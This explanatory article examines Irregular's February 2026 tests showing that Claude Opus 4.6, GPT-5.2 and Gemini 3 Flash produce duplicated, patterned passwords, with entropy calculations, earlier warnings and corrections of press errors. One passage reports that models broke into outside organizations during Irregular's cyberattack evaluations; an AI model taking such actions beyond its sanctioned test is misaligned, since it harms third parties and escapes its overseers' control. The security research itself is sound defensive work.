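# Duplicate and patterned passwords in Irregular's February 2026 chatbot tests

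## Random passwords, language models and the warnings before 2026

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini will write a password on request. The result usually looks like the output of a password manager, with a dozen or more letters, digits and symbols in no obvious order. But a language model, the program behind the chatbot, writes passwords as it writes any text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece given what came before, and attackers try likely passwords first. *Vibe Password Generation*, published by the AI security firm Irregular in February 2026, lists passwords from Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and the lists contain duplicates. Fifty requests to Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 30 different passwords, one of them 18 times. Security researchers had been warning of something like this since at least 2024.

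### Why a password has to be random

Guessing a password is mostly a matter of trying likely candidates before unlikely ones, and people make this easy by choosing predictable passwords. *Strength of Passwords*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a user who would have chosen "password" and will often choose "Password1" if a site requires a capital letter and a digit. The cybersecurity company Kaspersky (2024) studied 193 million leaked passwords and estimated that guessing programs using common words, common sequences and familiar swaps (@ for a, 3 for e) could use one graphics card to find 45% of them within a minute and 59% within an hour, if the most effective program were used for each password.

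When a password is drawn at random, every string of a given length is equally likely, so an attacker gains nothing by trying some strings before others. How hard the password is to guess then depends only on the number of possible strings. Password managers use a secure random generator, software that gives each character the same chance at each position. Someone who has seen the generator's earlier output still cannot work out what comes next.

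Testing such a generator requires many passwords. *That Was Then, This Is Now* (2019), a study of thirteen password managers, collected a million passwords for nearly every combination of manager, character set and length. The researchers checked how often each character appeared, then ran two further programs to look for subtler patterns.

The strength of a random password can be calculated from its length and the number of characters available. With 26 capital letters, 26 small letters, 10 digits and 8 symbols, there are 70 characters, so a 16-character password has 70¹⁶ possible values, about 3.3 × 10²⁹. Security researchers usually express this as entropy, a logarithmic measure of uncertainty in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. A character chosen with equal probability from 70 has log₂(70) ≈ 6.13 bits of entropy, so sixteen chosen independently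 have about 98.

For uneven draws the general formula, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, weighs each outcome by its probability p:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If one of the 70 characters appeared half the time and the other 69 shared the rest equally, the entropy of each character would fall from 6.13 bits to about 4.05. A 16-character password would then have 65 bits of entropy instead of 98, even though the passwords would still use all 70 characters.

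Entropy in this sense is a property of the process that generates a password, not of the finished string. The same 16 characters have 98 bits of entropy if a fair generator drew them and none if they came from a program that always prints them. Nobody can tell the two cases apart from one password, so a batch of passwords from the same source is much more informative.

### Guessing at a login page and guessing from a stolen file

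How much entropy a password needs depends on how many guesses the attacker gets. A site can count the attempts made at its login page and block further ones. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* limits consecutive failed attempts on one account to 100. A hundred guesses are enough to find a password near the top of the attacker's list, though they have almost no chance of finding one with 98 bits of entropy.

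Offline guessing requires a stolen file of password hashes. Most sites keep a hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password and very hard to reverse. An attacker who copies the file can hash candidate passwords on private hardware and compare the results with the stolen values, with no limit on the number of guesses. The speed depends on the hashing method. MD5, an old and fast one, allowed 164 billion guesses a second on the graphics card in Kaspersky's 2024 study, and a newer card reaches 220 billion, according to Kaspersky's *Cracked in under a minute* (2026). At that rate, one card could try every random 8-character password from the set of 70 in about 44 minutes, and every 16-character password in some 48 billion years.

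Slower hashing methods protect passwords much better. When a reader objected that no serious service still uses MD5, Alexey Antonov, who led the 2024 study, agreed that bcrypt, a slower method, is much harder to crack. But he said that many services still rely on weak hashes and that some leaked databases contain passwords in plain text.

*Pushing on String*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives rough thresholds for online and offline guessing. An online attacker might manage at most about a million guesses per account (about 20 bits), and a credible offline attacker at least 10¹⁴ (about 47 bits). A password between the two thresholds withstands guessing at the login page but not offline guessing after the password file leaks. A 16-character password far exceeds both thresholds, but only if its characters were drawn evenly at random.

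### How a language model chooses a character

A language model generates text through random draws that favor some tokens over others. Tokens are the pieces of text the model chooses one at a time. In ordinary prose a token is often a word or part of a word, but in the passwords discussed here it is often a single character. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software converts the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks one token. That token is added to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next position. A secure random generator gives every character the same probability, but a language model is trained to give high probability to whatever usually comes next.

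A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens. Dividing by a small T stretches the gaps between scores and makes the output more repetitive; dividing by a large T shrinks them and makes it more varied. As T approaches zero, the top candidate wins every time. An invented example with three candidate characters shows the size of the effect:

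| Candidate | Score | Probability at temperature 1.0 | Probability at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 66.5% | 77.1% |
| t | 1 | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 0 | 9.0% | 4.4% |

Three equally likely characters would carry 1.58 bits. This draw carries 1.20 bits at temperature 1.0 and 0.94 at 0.7.

The loss looks small for one character but compounds over a whole password. Suppose the most likely character at each of the sixteen positions were as probable as R. The string of those characters would then come back about once in 680 requests at temperature 1.0 and once in 64 at temperature 0.7. If three characters were equally likely at each position, any particular string of them would appear about once in 43 million requests. Duplicates arise the same way in real models, although these have many more candidates at each step and their probabilities are more uneven at some positions than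 at others.

### Trail of Bits, August 2024

The security consultancy Trail of Bits gave one early public warning in *Provisioning cloud infrastructure the wrong way, but faster*. In August 2024, one of its engineers asked ChatGPT 4o and Claude to help set up a Windows machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud with Terraform, a tool that builds such machines from a script. Both chatbots wrote working scripts with an administrator password already filled in. Claude added a reminder to change it, but the engineer doubted that many people would.

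The engineer then asked for better passwords. ChatGPT could have run code to call a secure random generator, but it wrote a list of "random" passwords as ordinary text. The engineer recognised these as likely next tokens and predicted that another user would probably get the same list. Claude gave a proper answer at first, but supplied its own passwords after a slight change of wording.

Asking the chatbots for a program to generate the passwords did not solve the problem either. Both wrote code that used Python's "random" module, which is not meant for security. They should have used the "secrets" module, which draws on a secure random generator.

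The post's account of the mechanism holds up well, but its evidence was a handful of screenshots from single conversations, and its prediction about other users was untested. Testing it would have required sending the same request many times and comparing the answers.

### Kaspersky, spring 2025

Antonov came closer to that the following spring. For World Password Day, Kaspersky (2025) reported that he had generated 1,000 passwords with each of ChatGPT, Meta's Llama and the Chinese model DeepSeek. Some coverage gives 1,000 as the total, and the press release from Kaspersky (2025) can be read that way. But the blog post has "each", and SecurityBrief UK's *Kaspersky warns AI password generators lack true randomness* (2025) quotes Antonov on a chart of 1,000 passwords from ChatGPT alone, so the test covered 3,000 passwords. Antonov rated 33% of ChatGPT's passwords too weak, compared with 87%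 of Llama's and 88% of DeepSeek's.

These ratings came from the guessing algorithms of the 2024 study, several of which use leaked human passwords to learn which characters tend to follow others. Kaspersky did not publish the pass mark for the AI passwords. In 2024 its press office called a password resistant if cracking it would take more than a year, and only 23% of the leaked passwords met that standard (Kaspersky, 2024). If Antonov used the same standard, ChatGPT's passwords did far better than the leaked human ones, with 67% passing, and the other two models' passwords did worse.

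The examples show why Llama and DeepSeek scored poorly. Both sometimes produced dictionary words with letters replaced by numbers or symbols, such as `B@n@n@7` and `S1mP1eL1on`, and both returned variants of "password", including `P@ssw0rd1` and `P@ssw0rd!23`. Guessing programs have handled such substitutions for years.

ChatGPT's passwords had a different weakness, and one that Kaspersky's algorithms were badly placed to detect. The blog post prints five of them, beginning with these three:

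- `qLUx@^9Wp#YZ`
- `LU#@^9WpYqxZ`
- `YLU@x#Wp9q^Z`

Kaspersky pointed out that characters such as 9, W, p, x and L recur. The first three passwords in fact use exactly the same twelve characters in different orders. The other two, `P@zq^XWLY#v9` and `v#@LqYXW^9pz`, differ in their characters only in that one has a capital P and the other a small p. Twelve characters drawn at random from 70 would match a given set of twelve different characters about once in 29 trillion attempts. An attacker who knew the set used in the first three would need at most 12! guesses, roughly 479 million, to find any of them. The graphics card in the 2024 study could make that many guesses against an MD5 hash in about three thousandths of a second. Training on human passwords would not lead an algorithm to try those twelve characters first, so the 33% figure probably understates how weak ChatGPT's passwords were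 against someone who had studied ChatGPT.

Kaspersky picked these examples, and they may have come from a single conversation, in which each password would influence the next. But the character counts for the full thousand also show a strong skew. Malay Mail, reading Kaspersky's chart, reported that thirteen characters each appeared more than 700 times in ChatGPT's passwords. If the passwords averaged twelve characters, like the printed ones, each character would have appeared about 170 times in an even draw from 70, and those thirteen made up at least three quarters of all the characters in ChatGPT's passwords. Llama overused # and p, and DeepSeek overused t and w.

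DeepSeek's chart looked the most even of the three, although its passwords got the worst rating. A character count ignores order, and a collection of disguised dictionary words can cover the alphabet widely while each word remains easy to guess. An even count is therefore necessary for a good generator but not sufficient.

Randomly drawn passwords often lack a symbol or a digit. Of all 12-character passwords from the set of 70 characters, about 36% are missing at least one of the two. With all 94 characters of a standard keyboard, which include many more symbols, the share is still about 27%. Kaspersky's complaint that 26% of ChatGPT's passwords, 32% of Llama's and 29% of DeepSeek's lacked a symbol or a digit is therefore weaker than it seems. Password managers avoid such omissions by requiring one character of each type. The omissions may break a site's rules, but they are not a sign of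 a predictable source.

Kaspersky also warned that a model could easily give two users the same password, a prediction Trail of Bits had already made. Kaspersky's 3,000 passwords made it possible to test this. Among a thousand 12-character passwords drawn uniformly at random, the chance of a repeat is about one in 28 quadrillion, so counting duplicates would have been more revealing than running any cracking algorithm. Kaspersky published no such count, and outsiders could not make one because only about fifteen of the passwords appeared in the blog post and the press coverage. The company also left out the prompt, the model versions and the number of passwords requested in each conversation. Neither Kaspersky nor Trail of Bits tested Gemini, and Claude appeared only in the Trail of Bits screenshots. At the start of 2026, no one had published a complete list of passwords from current models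 with the request that produced them.

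## How Irregular ran and published its tests

Irregular published both the request and the lists in February 2026, most likely on the 18th. Its post is undated, but press coverage began at 8:12 that morning with Manthorpe's *Are you using an AI-generated password?* (2026), a Sky News report on research that Irregular had "shared exclusively" with the broadcaster. The OECD's *AI-Generated Passwords Found Predictable and Insecure, Experts Warn* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has the same date. Field Effect's *Predictable credentials generated by AI tools introduce new risks* (2026), a security advisory published two days later, gives the release date as 18 February 2025. The year must be a mistake, because none of the models in Irregular's lists existed then.

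### Irregular and the companies it tested

Irregular is an Israeli company that Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded as Pattern Labs. In September 2025 it announced $80 million in funding, according to SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*. Its main business is testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and its password work is a sideline. In a typical test, according to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Irregular tells a model that it is in a safe, isolated environment and instructs it to hack a target. It then scores the model on its success or, if the task was impossible, on the techniques it tried.

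OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models were in the password test, have all hired Irregular to study how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud, according to Holmes, in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*. OpenAI cites the firm's evaluations in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Anthropic used Irregular's SOLVE scoring framework to assess the cyber risks of Claude 4, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* also lists a white paper written with Anthropic and a Google DeepMind paper whose researchers used Irregular's test platform. Irregular continued this work after the password post. In August, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into outside organizations during Irregular's tests. The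 labs blamed a misconfiguration.

Irregular did not mention these clients in the password post. A security firm gains from an alarming result but has little reason to embarrass its own customers. Readers can check the duplicates without trusting the firm, because it published its prompt and 50 passwords from each of three models, and anyone with paid access to the models could repeat the test. It is harder to check what Irregular left out of the post, including at least one batch of Claude passwords.

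### Fifty fresh conversations

Irregular's scripts sent the request "Please generate a password." 50 times each to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, using a new conversation every time. GPT-5.2 often offered several passwords at once, for a total of 135 in its 50 answers, and Irregular listed only the first from each answer. Irregular also tried Gemini 3 Pro but published no list for it.

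Opening a new conversation each time makes the test resemble 50 strangers who each ask for a password in their first message. If one person asks 50 times in the same conversation, each answer influences the next, so the batch might contain more or fewer duplicates and would provide little evidence about whether two strangers get the same password.

Irregular used a fixed four-word request, so its frequencies may not apply to other wordings. A request for "a strong password for my bank" could favor different strings, and many people also have to specify a length or ask for a symbol because a site requires it. An attacker using Irregular's frequencies would be relying on victims having typed a similar request.

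Fifty requests are plenty to show that a source is not random, since the chance of even one duplicate among 50 random 16-character passwords is about one in 2.7 × 10²⁶. They are much less useful for finding passwords that a model repeats less often. A password that a model gives 10% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of being absent from 50 answers, but one that it gives 1% of the time has about a 60% chance.

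### Temperature 0.7 and the missing system prompt

A coding agent, a language model that writes software and can run commands, wrote the scripts and set the temperature to 0.7, which Irregular admitted it "did not initially notice". The firm calls 0.7 common and recommended. Chat apps generally don't let users control the temperature, so someone typing the same request into an app cannot tell whether it runs at 0.7.

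Irregular then repeated the Claude test ten times each at the lowest and highest temperatures that Claude allows. At 0.0, Opus 4.6 gave `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` all ten times, the same string it had given 18 times in 50 at 0.7. At 1.0, it gave that string twice, and the other eight answers were all different. Irregular concluded that the passwords at 1.0 did not seem significantly different from those at 0.7, and that users could not fix the problem by raising the temperature.

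The first half of that conclusion has little evidence behind it. If the string's true share had stayed at 36%, about a quarter of ten-request tests would still have produced it at most twice. There is also good reason to think the share fell. The ten identical answers at temperature 0.0 indicate that each character of the string is the model's most likely next character after the ones before it, and raising the temperature always lowers that character's probability.

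The size of the fall depends on how many characters the model is uncertain about. If each of the sixteen characters had one plausible alternative and all sixteen choices were equally uncertain, a 36% share at temperature 0.7 would drop to about 11% at 1.0. If only two characters were uncertain in this way, the share would drop only to about 33%. Two appearances in ten are compatible with either figure. The string would therefore probably appear less than 36% of the time at 1.0, but a string that appears in even one of every nine requests is useless as a password.

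Irregular reached Claude through AWS Bedrock, an Amazon service that lets programs use models from several companies. Anthropic's own apps place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's first message, but Bedrock does not. Irregular noted that Claude might therefore behave slightly differently in the apps. The system prompt could change which password is most common and how often it appears, so the 36% is not an estimate of how many people using the Claude app would get that string.

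The same caution applies to GPT-5.2, which Irregular reached through OpenAI's interface for programmers, not ChatGPT. Irregular did use the ordinary web interface for a side test of Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator. When asked to choose a random password and draw it on a sticky note, the generator usually produced one that followed the Gemini pattern. This is some evidence that the patterns also appear in a consumer product, though Irregular gave no count.

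### Two batches of Claude passwords

Press reports gave two sets of figures for Claude, which describe separate batches of passwords. Manthorpe wrote that a sample of 50 passwords contained only 23 distinct ones and that `K9#mPx$vL2nQ8wR` appeared ten times. Malwarebytes' *AI-generated passwords are a security risk* (2026) and NDTV repeated those numbers. ITPro's *Using AI to generate passwords is a terrible idea, experts warn* instead gave the figures from Irregular's post, 30 distinct passwords and one that appeared 18 times. All four outlets called the model simply "Claude", so a reader who compared them might well have suspected a miscount.

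| | Batch reported by Sky News | Batch in Irregular's post |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "Claude", version not given | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Passwords | 50 | 50 |
| Distinct passwords | 23 | 30 |
| Surplus copies (passwords minus distinct passwords) | 27 | 20 |
| Most common password | `K9#mPx$vL2nQ8wR` | `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` |
| Times it appeared | 10 | 18 |

The Sky News batch has more repetition overall, but the Opus 4.6 batch repeats its most common password more often. An attacker with one guess could match 18 of the 50 passwords in the Opus 4.6 batch, compared with 10 in the Sky News batch. Covering every password would take 30 guesses for the Opus 4.6 batch and 23 for the Sky News batch.

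Manthorpe printed four passwords from the Sky News batch, none of which appears in the Opus 4.6 list. If Opus 4.6 had given `K9#mPx$vL2nQ8wR` a fifth of the time under the published conditions, the chance that it would never appear in 50 requests would have been about one in 70,000. Irregular must have used another Claude model for the Sky News batch, or the same model with a different prompt or settings.

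No source identifies the model that produced the Sky News batch. The nearest clue is Irregular's remark that `K7#mP9` is a common opening for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The most common password in the Sky News batch opens with `K9#mP`, which matches the first five characters of that opening except for the digit. Irregular may have collected the batch from one of these older models and rerun the test on Opus 4.6 for its post, but this is a guess.

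Similar openings are weak evidence in any case. At temperature 1.0, Opus 4.6 itself produced `K9$mP2xL#nQ5vR8`, which has the same first six characters as `K9$mP2vL#nX5qR@j` from the Sky News batch. The security company GitGuardian later found that passwords from Claude Opus always began with a lowercase letter and those from Claude Haiku and Sonnet 4.6 with a capital. But more than half of Irregular's Opus 4.6 passwords begin with a capital G, so the opening evidently depends on the test conditions as well as the model.

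Sky News also tried Claude, and the first password it got was `K9#mPx@4vLp2Qn8R`. This password has the same first six characters as the most common one in Irregular's batch, and 13 of its 16 characters also occur in that one, but it does not duplicate any password that Manthorpe printed. A fair generator drawing from 70 characters would produce a given six-character opening about once in 118 billion attempts. The match is informative even with one password because the opening to look for was already known from Irregular's batch.

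Manthorpe described the research as "verified by Sky News", a strong phrase for a check with one published password. The article doesn't give the model, prompt or settings used for the check. Sky News probably used the ordinary Claude app, since it was a newsroom testing a claim about chatbots. If so, the match suggests that the pattern persists despite Anthropic's system prompt, but it cannot show how often app users receive identical passwords.

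### Errors about the prompt

Several outlets described a more demanding request than the one Irregular published. Gizmodo's *AI-Generated Passwords Are Apparently Quite Easy to Crack* reported that Irregular had asked for secure 16-character passwords with special characters, numbers and letters. TechRadar's *Don't trust AI to come up with a strong new password* gave the same length and mix of characters, and the news digest Briefly's *LLM-generated passwords 'fundamentally weak,' experts say* also gave the length as 16. TechSpot wrote "6-character", probably a typo for "16-character".

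The published prompt doesn't specify a length or character types, so the passwords in the lists vary in length. Opus 4.6 gave passwords of 14 to 16 characters, Gemini 3 Flash gave 14 to 18, and the first passwords in GPT-5.2's answers have 16 to 24. The figure of 16 may come from Irregular's description of its first Claude password, which had 16 characters of mixed types, or from its strength calculation for a 16-character password.

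The mistake changes what the test seems to show. The models mixed letters, digits and symbols without being asked to. If Irregular had requested that mixture, its presence in the answers would only show that the models followed instructions. Irregular's published lists also do not cover requests for 16 mixed characters.

TechSpot's version is more misleading, because a six-character password is too short even when a secure random generator creates it. The graphics card in Kaspersky's 2024 study could try all 118 billion possibilities against an MD5 hash in under a second. TechSpot's readers could reasonably conclude that the passwords were weak because they were short.

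Irregular made 50 separate requests to Claude Opus 4.6, which had no record in any of them of the passwords it had already given. Gizmodo instead wrote that the researchers had asked for "50 unique passwords", which would make the duplicates a failure to follow instructions that a model could avoid by checking its own list.

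## The 50 passwords from Claude Opus 4.6

A recount of the list that Irregular published for Claude Opus 4.6 confirms the firm's figures. `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, which Irregular calls the "preferred" password, appears 18 times, three other passwords appear twice each, and 26 appear once.

### Counting the duplicates

| Password | Times in 50 | Surplus copies |
|---|---|---|
| `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` | 18 | 17 |
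| `g7#Lm9$kQ2&xP4!` | 2 | 1 |
| `j7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!` | 2 | 1 |
| `K9$mTq2&vLpX#8nR` | 2 | 1 |
| 26 others | 1 each | 0 |

Some press coverage got the duplicates slightly wrong. TechSpot wrote that there were "20 duplicates, 18 of which were the exact same string", and CybersecAsia, a security news site, also counted 18 identical strings among 20 duplicates. The 20 excludes the first appearance of each password, but the 18 includes it. The preferred string accounts for 17 of 20 duplicates if first appearances are excluded, or 18 of 24 if they are included.

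The list also gives a rough probability, about one in eight, that two people who send Irregular's exact request under its conditions will get the same password. The 50 answers form 1,225 pairs, and 156 of them match. In 153 of the matching pairs, both passwords are the preferred string.

The model can produce more than these 30 distinct passwords. A standard estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for codebreaking, takes the share of items seen exactly once as the probability that the next item will be new. Here that share is 26 in 50, so a 51st request would be about as likely to produce a new password as to repeat an old one. A new password would probably still resemble earlier ones, because most of the 26 are close variants of each other.

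### One template with small changes

Every password on the list begins with a letter. The first letter is G in 26 of them, k in 9, g in 7, and x, T, j and K in 2 each. The second character is 7 in 46 of the 50.

Those 46 share much more than the digit 7. In all of them, the sixth character is 9, and the third and seventh are # and $, in either order. The other four of the first eight characters are letters. A fair generator using 70 characters would produce a password that fits this template about once in 39 million tries. The other four of the 50 passwords are the two that begin with T and the two copies of `K9$mTq2&vLpX#8nR`.

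Lining up a few of the passwords shows how little they vary:

| Characters 1–8 | Characters 9–12 | Characters 13–16 | Times in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `G7$kL9#m` | `Q2&x` | `P4!w` | 18 |
| `j7$kL9#m` | `Q2&x` | `P4!` | 2 |
| `G7$kL9#m` | `W2&x` | `Q4!p` | 1 |
| `g7#Lm9$k` | `Q2&x` | `P4!` | 2 |
| `k7#Tm9$x` | `Q2&p` | `L4!w` | 1 |

The second password is the preferred string with a different first letter and no final w. Ignoring case, the third has the same sixteen characters as the preferred string, with Q, P and w rearranged. The fourth starts with the preferred string's first eight characters in a different order, with a lowercase g, and the next seven are identical. The fifth begins with k and has only one letter that the preferred string lacks, a T in place of the G.

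Ignoring case, 24 of the 50 passwords contain only characters from the sixteen in the preferred string. Kaspersky's examples from ChatGPT had the same weakness, with three passwords that rearranged the same twelve characters.

The 26 passwords that begin with G all continue with `7$kL9#m`, so they are identical for eight characters. They separate only at the ninth, tenth and eleventh:

| Position in the preferred string | Passwords that match it up to here | Share of those that matched before |
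|---|---|---|
| 1 (`G`) | 26 of 50 | 52% |
| 2 to 8 (`7$kL9#m`) | 26 of 26 | 100% |
| 9 (`Q`) | 21 of 26 | 81% |
| 10 (`2`) | 19 of 21 | 90% |
| 11 (`&`) | 18 of 19 | 95% |
| 12 to 16 (`xP4!w`) | 18 of 18 | 100% |

Multiplying the shares gives 36%, the overall frequency of the preferred string. About half of the answers differ from it at the first character. Of the answers that start with G, about two in three match the whole string.

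Only 21 of the 50 passwords share the most common ending, w, and 18 of those are copies of the most common password. CybersecAsia therefore overstates how similar the endings are when it says that most of the passwords start and end with the same characters. Thirty-three of the passwords have 16 characters, 12 have 15 and 5 have 14.

### Which characters appear

The characters L, 9, m, 2, $ and # appear in all 50 passwords. The L is always uppercase and the m always lowercase. Q and X also appear in every password, in either uppercase or lowercase. The characters 5 and @ each appear in only one password, and the digits 0, 1, 3 and 6 never appear. The asterisk is also absent, although Gemini used it often.

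All four passwords that Manthorpe printed from the other Claude batch, which Irregular gave to Sky News, also contain the six constant characters. The password that Sky News obtained in its own check contains all of them except the $. The pattern therefore seems to extend beyond one batch, whichever Claude model produced the other passwords.

Irregular wrote, and TechSpot repeated, that most letters of the alphabet never appeared in the 50 passwords. This is true only if uppercase and lowercase letters count separately, in which case 30 of the 52 are missing. If case is ignored, 12 of the 26 are missing.

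The missing letters include all five vowels. The 50 passwords contain 778 characters, and drawing evenly from 70 characters would have produced about 111 vowels. Without vowels, the passwords cannot contain ordinary English words, unlike the disguised dictionary words that Kaspersky found in the output of Llama and DeepSeek. A guessing program built around words and common substitutions would therefore do badly against them, while one built around the patterns in Claude's passwords would do much better.

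### No repeated characters

None of the 50 passwords contains the same character twice. Irregular considered this very unlikely for random passwords and suggested that Claude avoids repeats because a repeated character looks less random.

For a single password, the lack of repeats means little. The first of sixteen characters can be anything, the second must differ from the first, the third from both, and so on. With 70 characters available, the probability that all sixteen differ is

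70/70 × 69/70 × 68/70 × … × 55/70 ≈ 0.16

About one in six random 16-character passwords has no repeated character, compared with one in five at 15 characters and one in four at 14.

A fair generator would produce 50 passwords of the lengths on Irregular's list, none with a repeated character, about once in 10³⁸ attempts. Much of that improbability comes from the preferred string, which is counted 18 times. Counting each of the 30 distinct passwords only once still gives odds of about one in 10²². These figures assume a set of 70 characters, but using all 94 characters of a standard keyboard makes no practical difference. About 26% of random 16-character passwords would then have no repeated characters, and a run of 50 would still be all but impossible.

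None of the passwords contains both the uppercase and lowercase forms of the same letter, which is a stricter condition than the one Irregular noted. Only about 3% of random 16-character passwords meet it.

*LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (Schneier, 2026) quoted Irregular's observations on the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog, and readers argued about the point in the comments. Clive Robinson objected that a sequence can be random without containing repeats, as in a shuffled pack of cards, which has 52 different values in random order. Matthias Urlichs replied that password generators choose each character separately, as if returning each card to the pack before drawing the next. Robinson then said that shuffling and dealing is better for short strings, since returning the cards is inefficient and can leak information. Urlichs asked why, but Robinson's later comments dealt with other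 matters.

Robinson is right that a generator could shuffle 70 characters, take the first 16 and produce excellent passwords. Ruling out repeats would reduce their entropy only from 98 bits to about 95. The lack of repeats is evidence that the generator did not draw each character independently, but it does not by itself make a password weak.

Shuffling cannot explain the rest of Claude's list, however. In a fair shuffle, G and g are different characters, so nearly four in five 16-character deals would include both forms of at least one letter. Any six characters chosen in advance would appear together in only about one deal in 16,000, but L, 9, m, 2, $ and # appear in all 50 passwords. A fair shuffle would also almost never deal the same 16 characters in the same order twice, and one of Claude's passwords appears 18 times.

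### The same habits in other models

Other language models have shown similar patterns when asked for random numbers. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, trained only to continue text, with four versions trained further to follow instructions and give answers people like. They collected 1,500 whole numbers between 0 and 10 from each model, one per request. The versions with further training strongly favored 7. The base model also chose 7 most often, but its answers were spread much more evenly.

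West and Potts then asked for ten numbers in a row, a task closer to writing a password. The most common number of repeats in truly random sequences of this length is three, and the base model matched that. For every version with further training, it was zero. People also tend to avoid repeats when making up random sequences. These findings support Irregular's guess about why Claude's passwords have no repeats, but only by analogy. Outsiders cannot run the same comparison on Claude because Anthropic has not released its base models.

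Each model's choices were more even overall in the sequences, where it could see the numbers it had already written, than in the single numbers. Rob Russell, a commenter on Schneier's blog, may have seen the same effect with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Russell could not get it to repeat a password in several tries, although the first 50 all began with a capital letter. If Russell requested those 50 together, the model could see its earlier answers, unlike Opus 4.6 in Irregular's test.

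The preferred string starts with G and 7, which another model also chose often when asked for random characters. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for uniformly random choices, 200 times for each type of request. It chose 7 in 97% of the answers when asked for a number from 1 to 10, and G in 47% when asked for a letter of the alphabet. On Irregular's list, 52% of the passwords begin with a capital G and 92% have a 7 in second place.

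The match on G may be a coincidence. When Jang and colleagues asked five other model families for a number from 1 to 100, the favorites were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1, so one model's habit is weak evidence of another's. The preference for 7 is more widespread, and people share it. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025), a study of language models as random number generators, cites a YouTube channel's survey in which 200,000 people were asked for a number from 1 to 100. They tended to choose numbers containing a 7, such as 7, 37, 73 and 77.

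When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, its usual choice between 1 and 100, it picked 37 in 52% of its answers. Irregular did not test this with Claude, but if Claude behaves similarly, a user who rejects its most common password and asks for another may get the next most common one.

### The runs at other temperatures

In Irregular's two ten-request runs, the preferred string came back every time at temperature 0.0 and twice at 1.0.

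The result at temperature 0.0 fits the list well, because at each point where the passwords at 0.7 diverge, most of them follow the preferred string. Ten identical answers do not prove that no other answer is possible. Anthropic warns in its documentation that results are not fully deterministic even at 0.0, and a string that the model produces 74% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of being all ten answers.

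The run at 1.0 matters more in practice because 1.0 is Claude's default temperature on the Amazon service that Irregular used, according to *Request and Response* in the AWS documentation. Passwords from a program that doesn't change the setting should therefore resemble these ten more closely than the 50 at 0.7.

Ten requests are too few to show a drop from 18 in 50. The 95% confidence interval for two in ten is about 6% to 51%, which contains the entire interval for 18 in 50, about 24% to 50%.

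The list of 50 offers another way to estimate the effect of the higher temperature. Claude does not reveal the probabilities behind its choices, but the shares at each point where the passwords separate can stand in for them. By the temperature formula, moving from 0.7 to 1.0 amounts to raising each probability to the power 0.7 and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. If each character is one token, this gives the following shares:

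| Character in the preferred string | Share at 0.7, from the list | Estimated share at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| `G` | 52% | 39% |
| `Q` | 81% | 70% |
| `2` | 90% | 80% |
| `&` | 95% | 88% |
| Whole string | 36% | 19% |

The estimate is rough because some of the shares are calculated from only about twenty passwords. It also leaves out alternatives too rare to appear on the list, and including them would lower the figure somewhat. Still, 19% is very close to the two in ten that Irregular observed. Telling a true share of 19% from one of 36% with reasonable confidence would take about a hundred requests at each temperature.

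The other passwords from the 1.0 run strengthen Irregular's case against raising the temperature. Two of them, `G7$kL9#mP2xQ!vN8` and `G7$kL9#mQ2xP!vN4`, had each appeared once among the 50 generated at 0.7. Including the two copies of the preferred string, four of the ten passwords were already on that list. A fifth, `k7#Tm9$vLp2&xQ!8`, differs from a listed password only in the order of its last two characters.

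The character patterns also persisted. All ten passwords contain L, 9, m, 2, $ and #, and none repeats a letter in either case. The template was slightly less consistent at the higher temperature, fitting seven of the ten passwords, compared with 46 of the 50 at 0.7. One password that begins with G has a Q in fifth place, where all 26 G passwords on the list have an L.

A temperature above 1.0 might loosen the patterns further, but Claude does not accept one. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* found that other models' preferences for certain numbers remained strong even at very high temperatures. In one test, Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to give one answer 70% of the time and another 30%. They calculated that producing that split would require a temperature of about 17, well above GPT-4o's maximum of 2, if the gap in scores was as large as some they measured.

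Anyone who wants to run the missing hundred requests has limited time. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the API version dated 21 October 2026. Earlier versions still accept non-default temperatures for Opus 4.6, but not for Claude 4.7 and later models. Anthropic guarantees that Opus 4.6 will be available only until 5 February 2027. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for the service that Irregular used.

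## GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 compared with Claude

Almost all the exact duplicates in the three published lists are Claude's. GPT-5.2 gave one password twice in its 50 answers, and Gemini 3 Flash repeated none. Both models still followed strong patterns, some stronger than Irregular reported.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct passwords in 50 | 30 | 49 | 50 |
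| Most common first character | `G` (26) | `v` (44) | `k` (21), then `K` (20) |
| Most common first eight characters | `G7$kL9#m` (26) | `vQ7!mZ2#` (18) | `kP9#vR2!` (4) |
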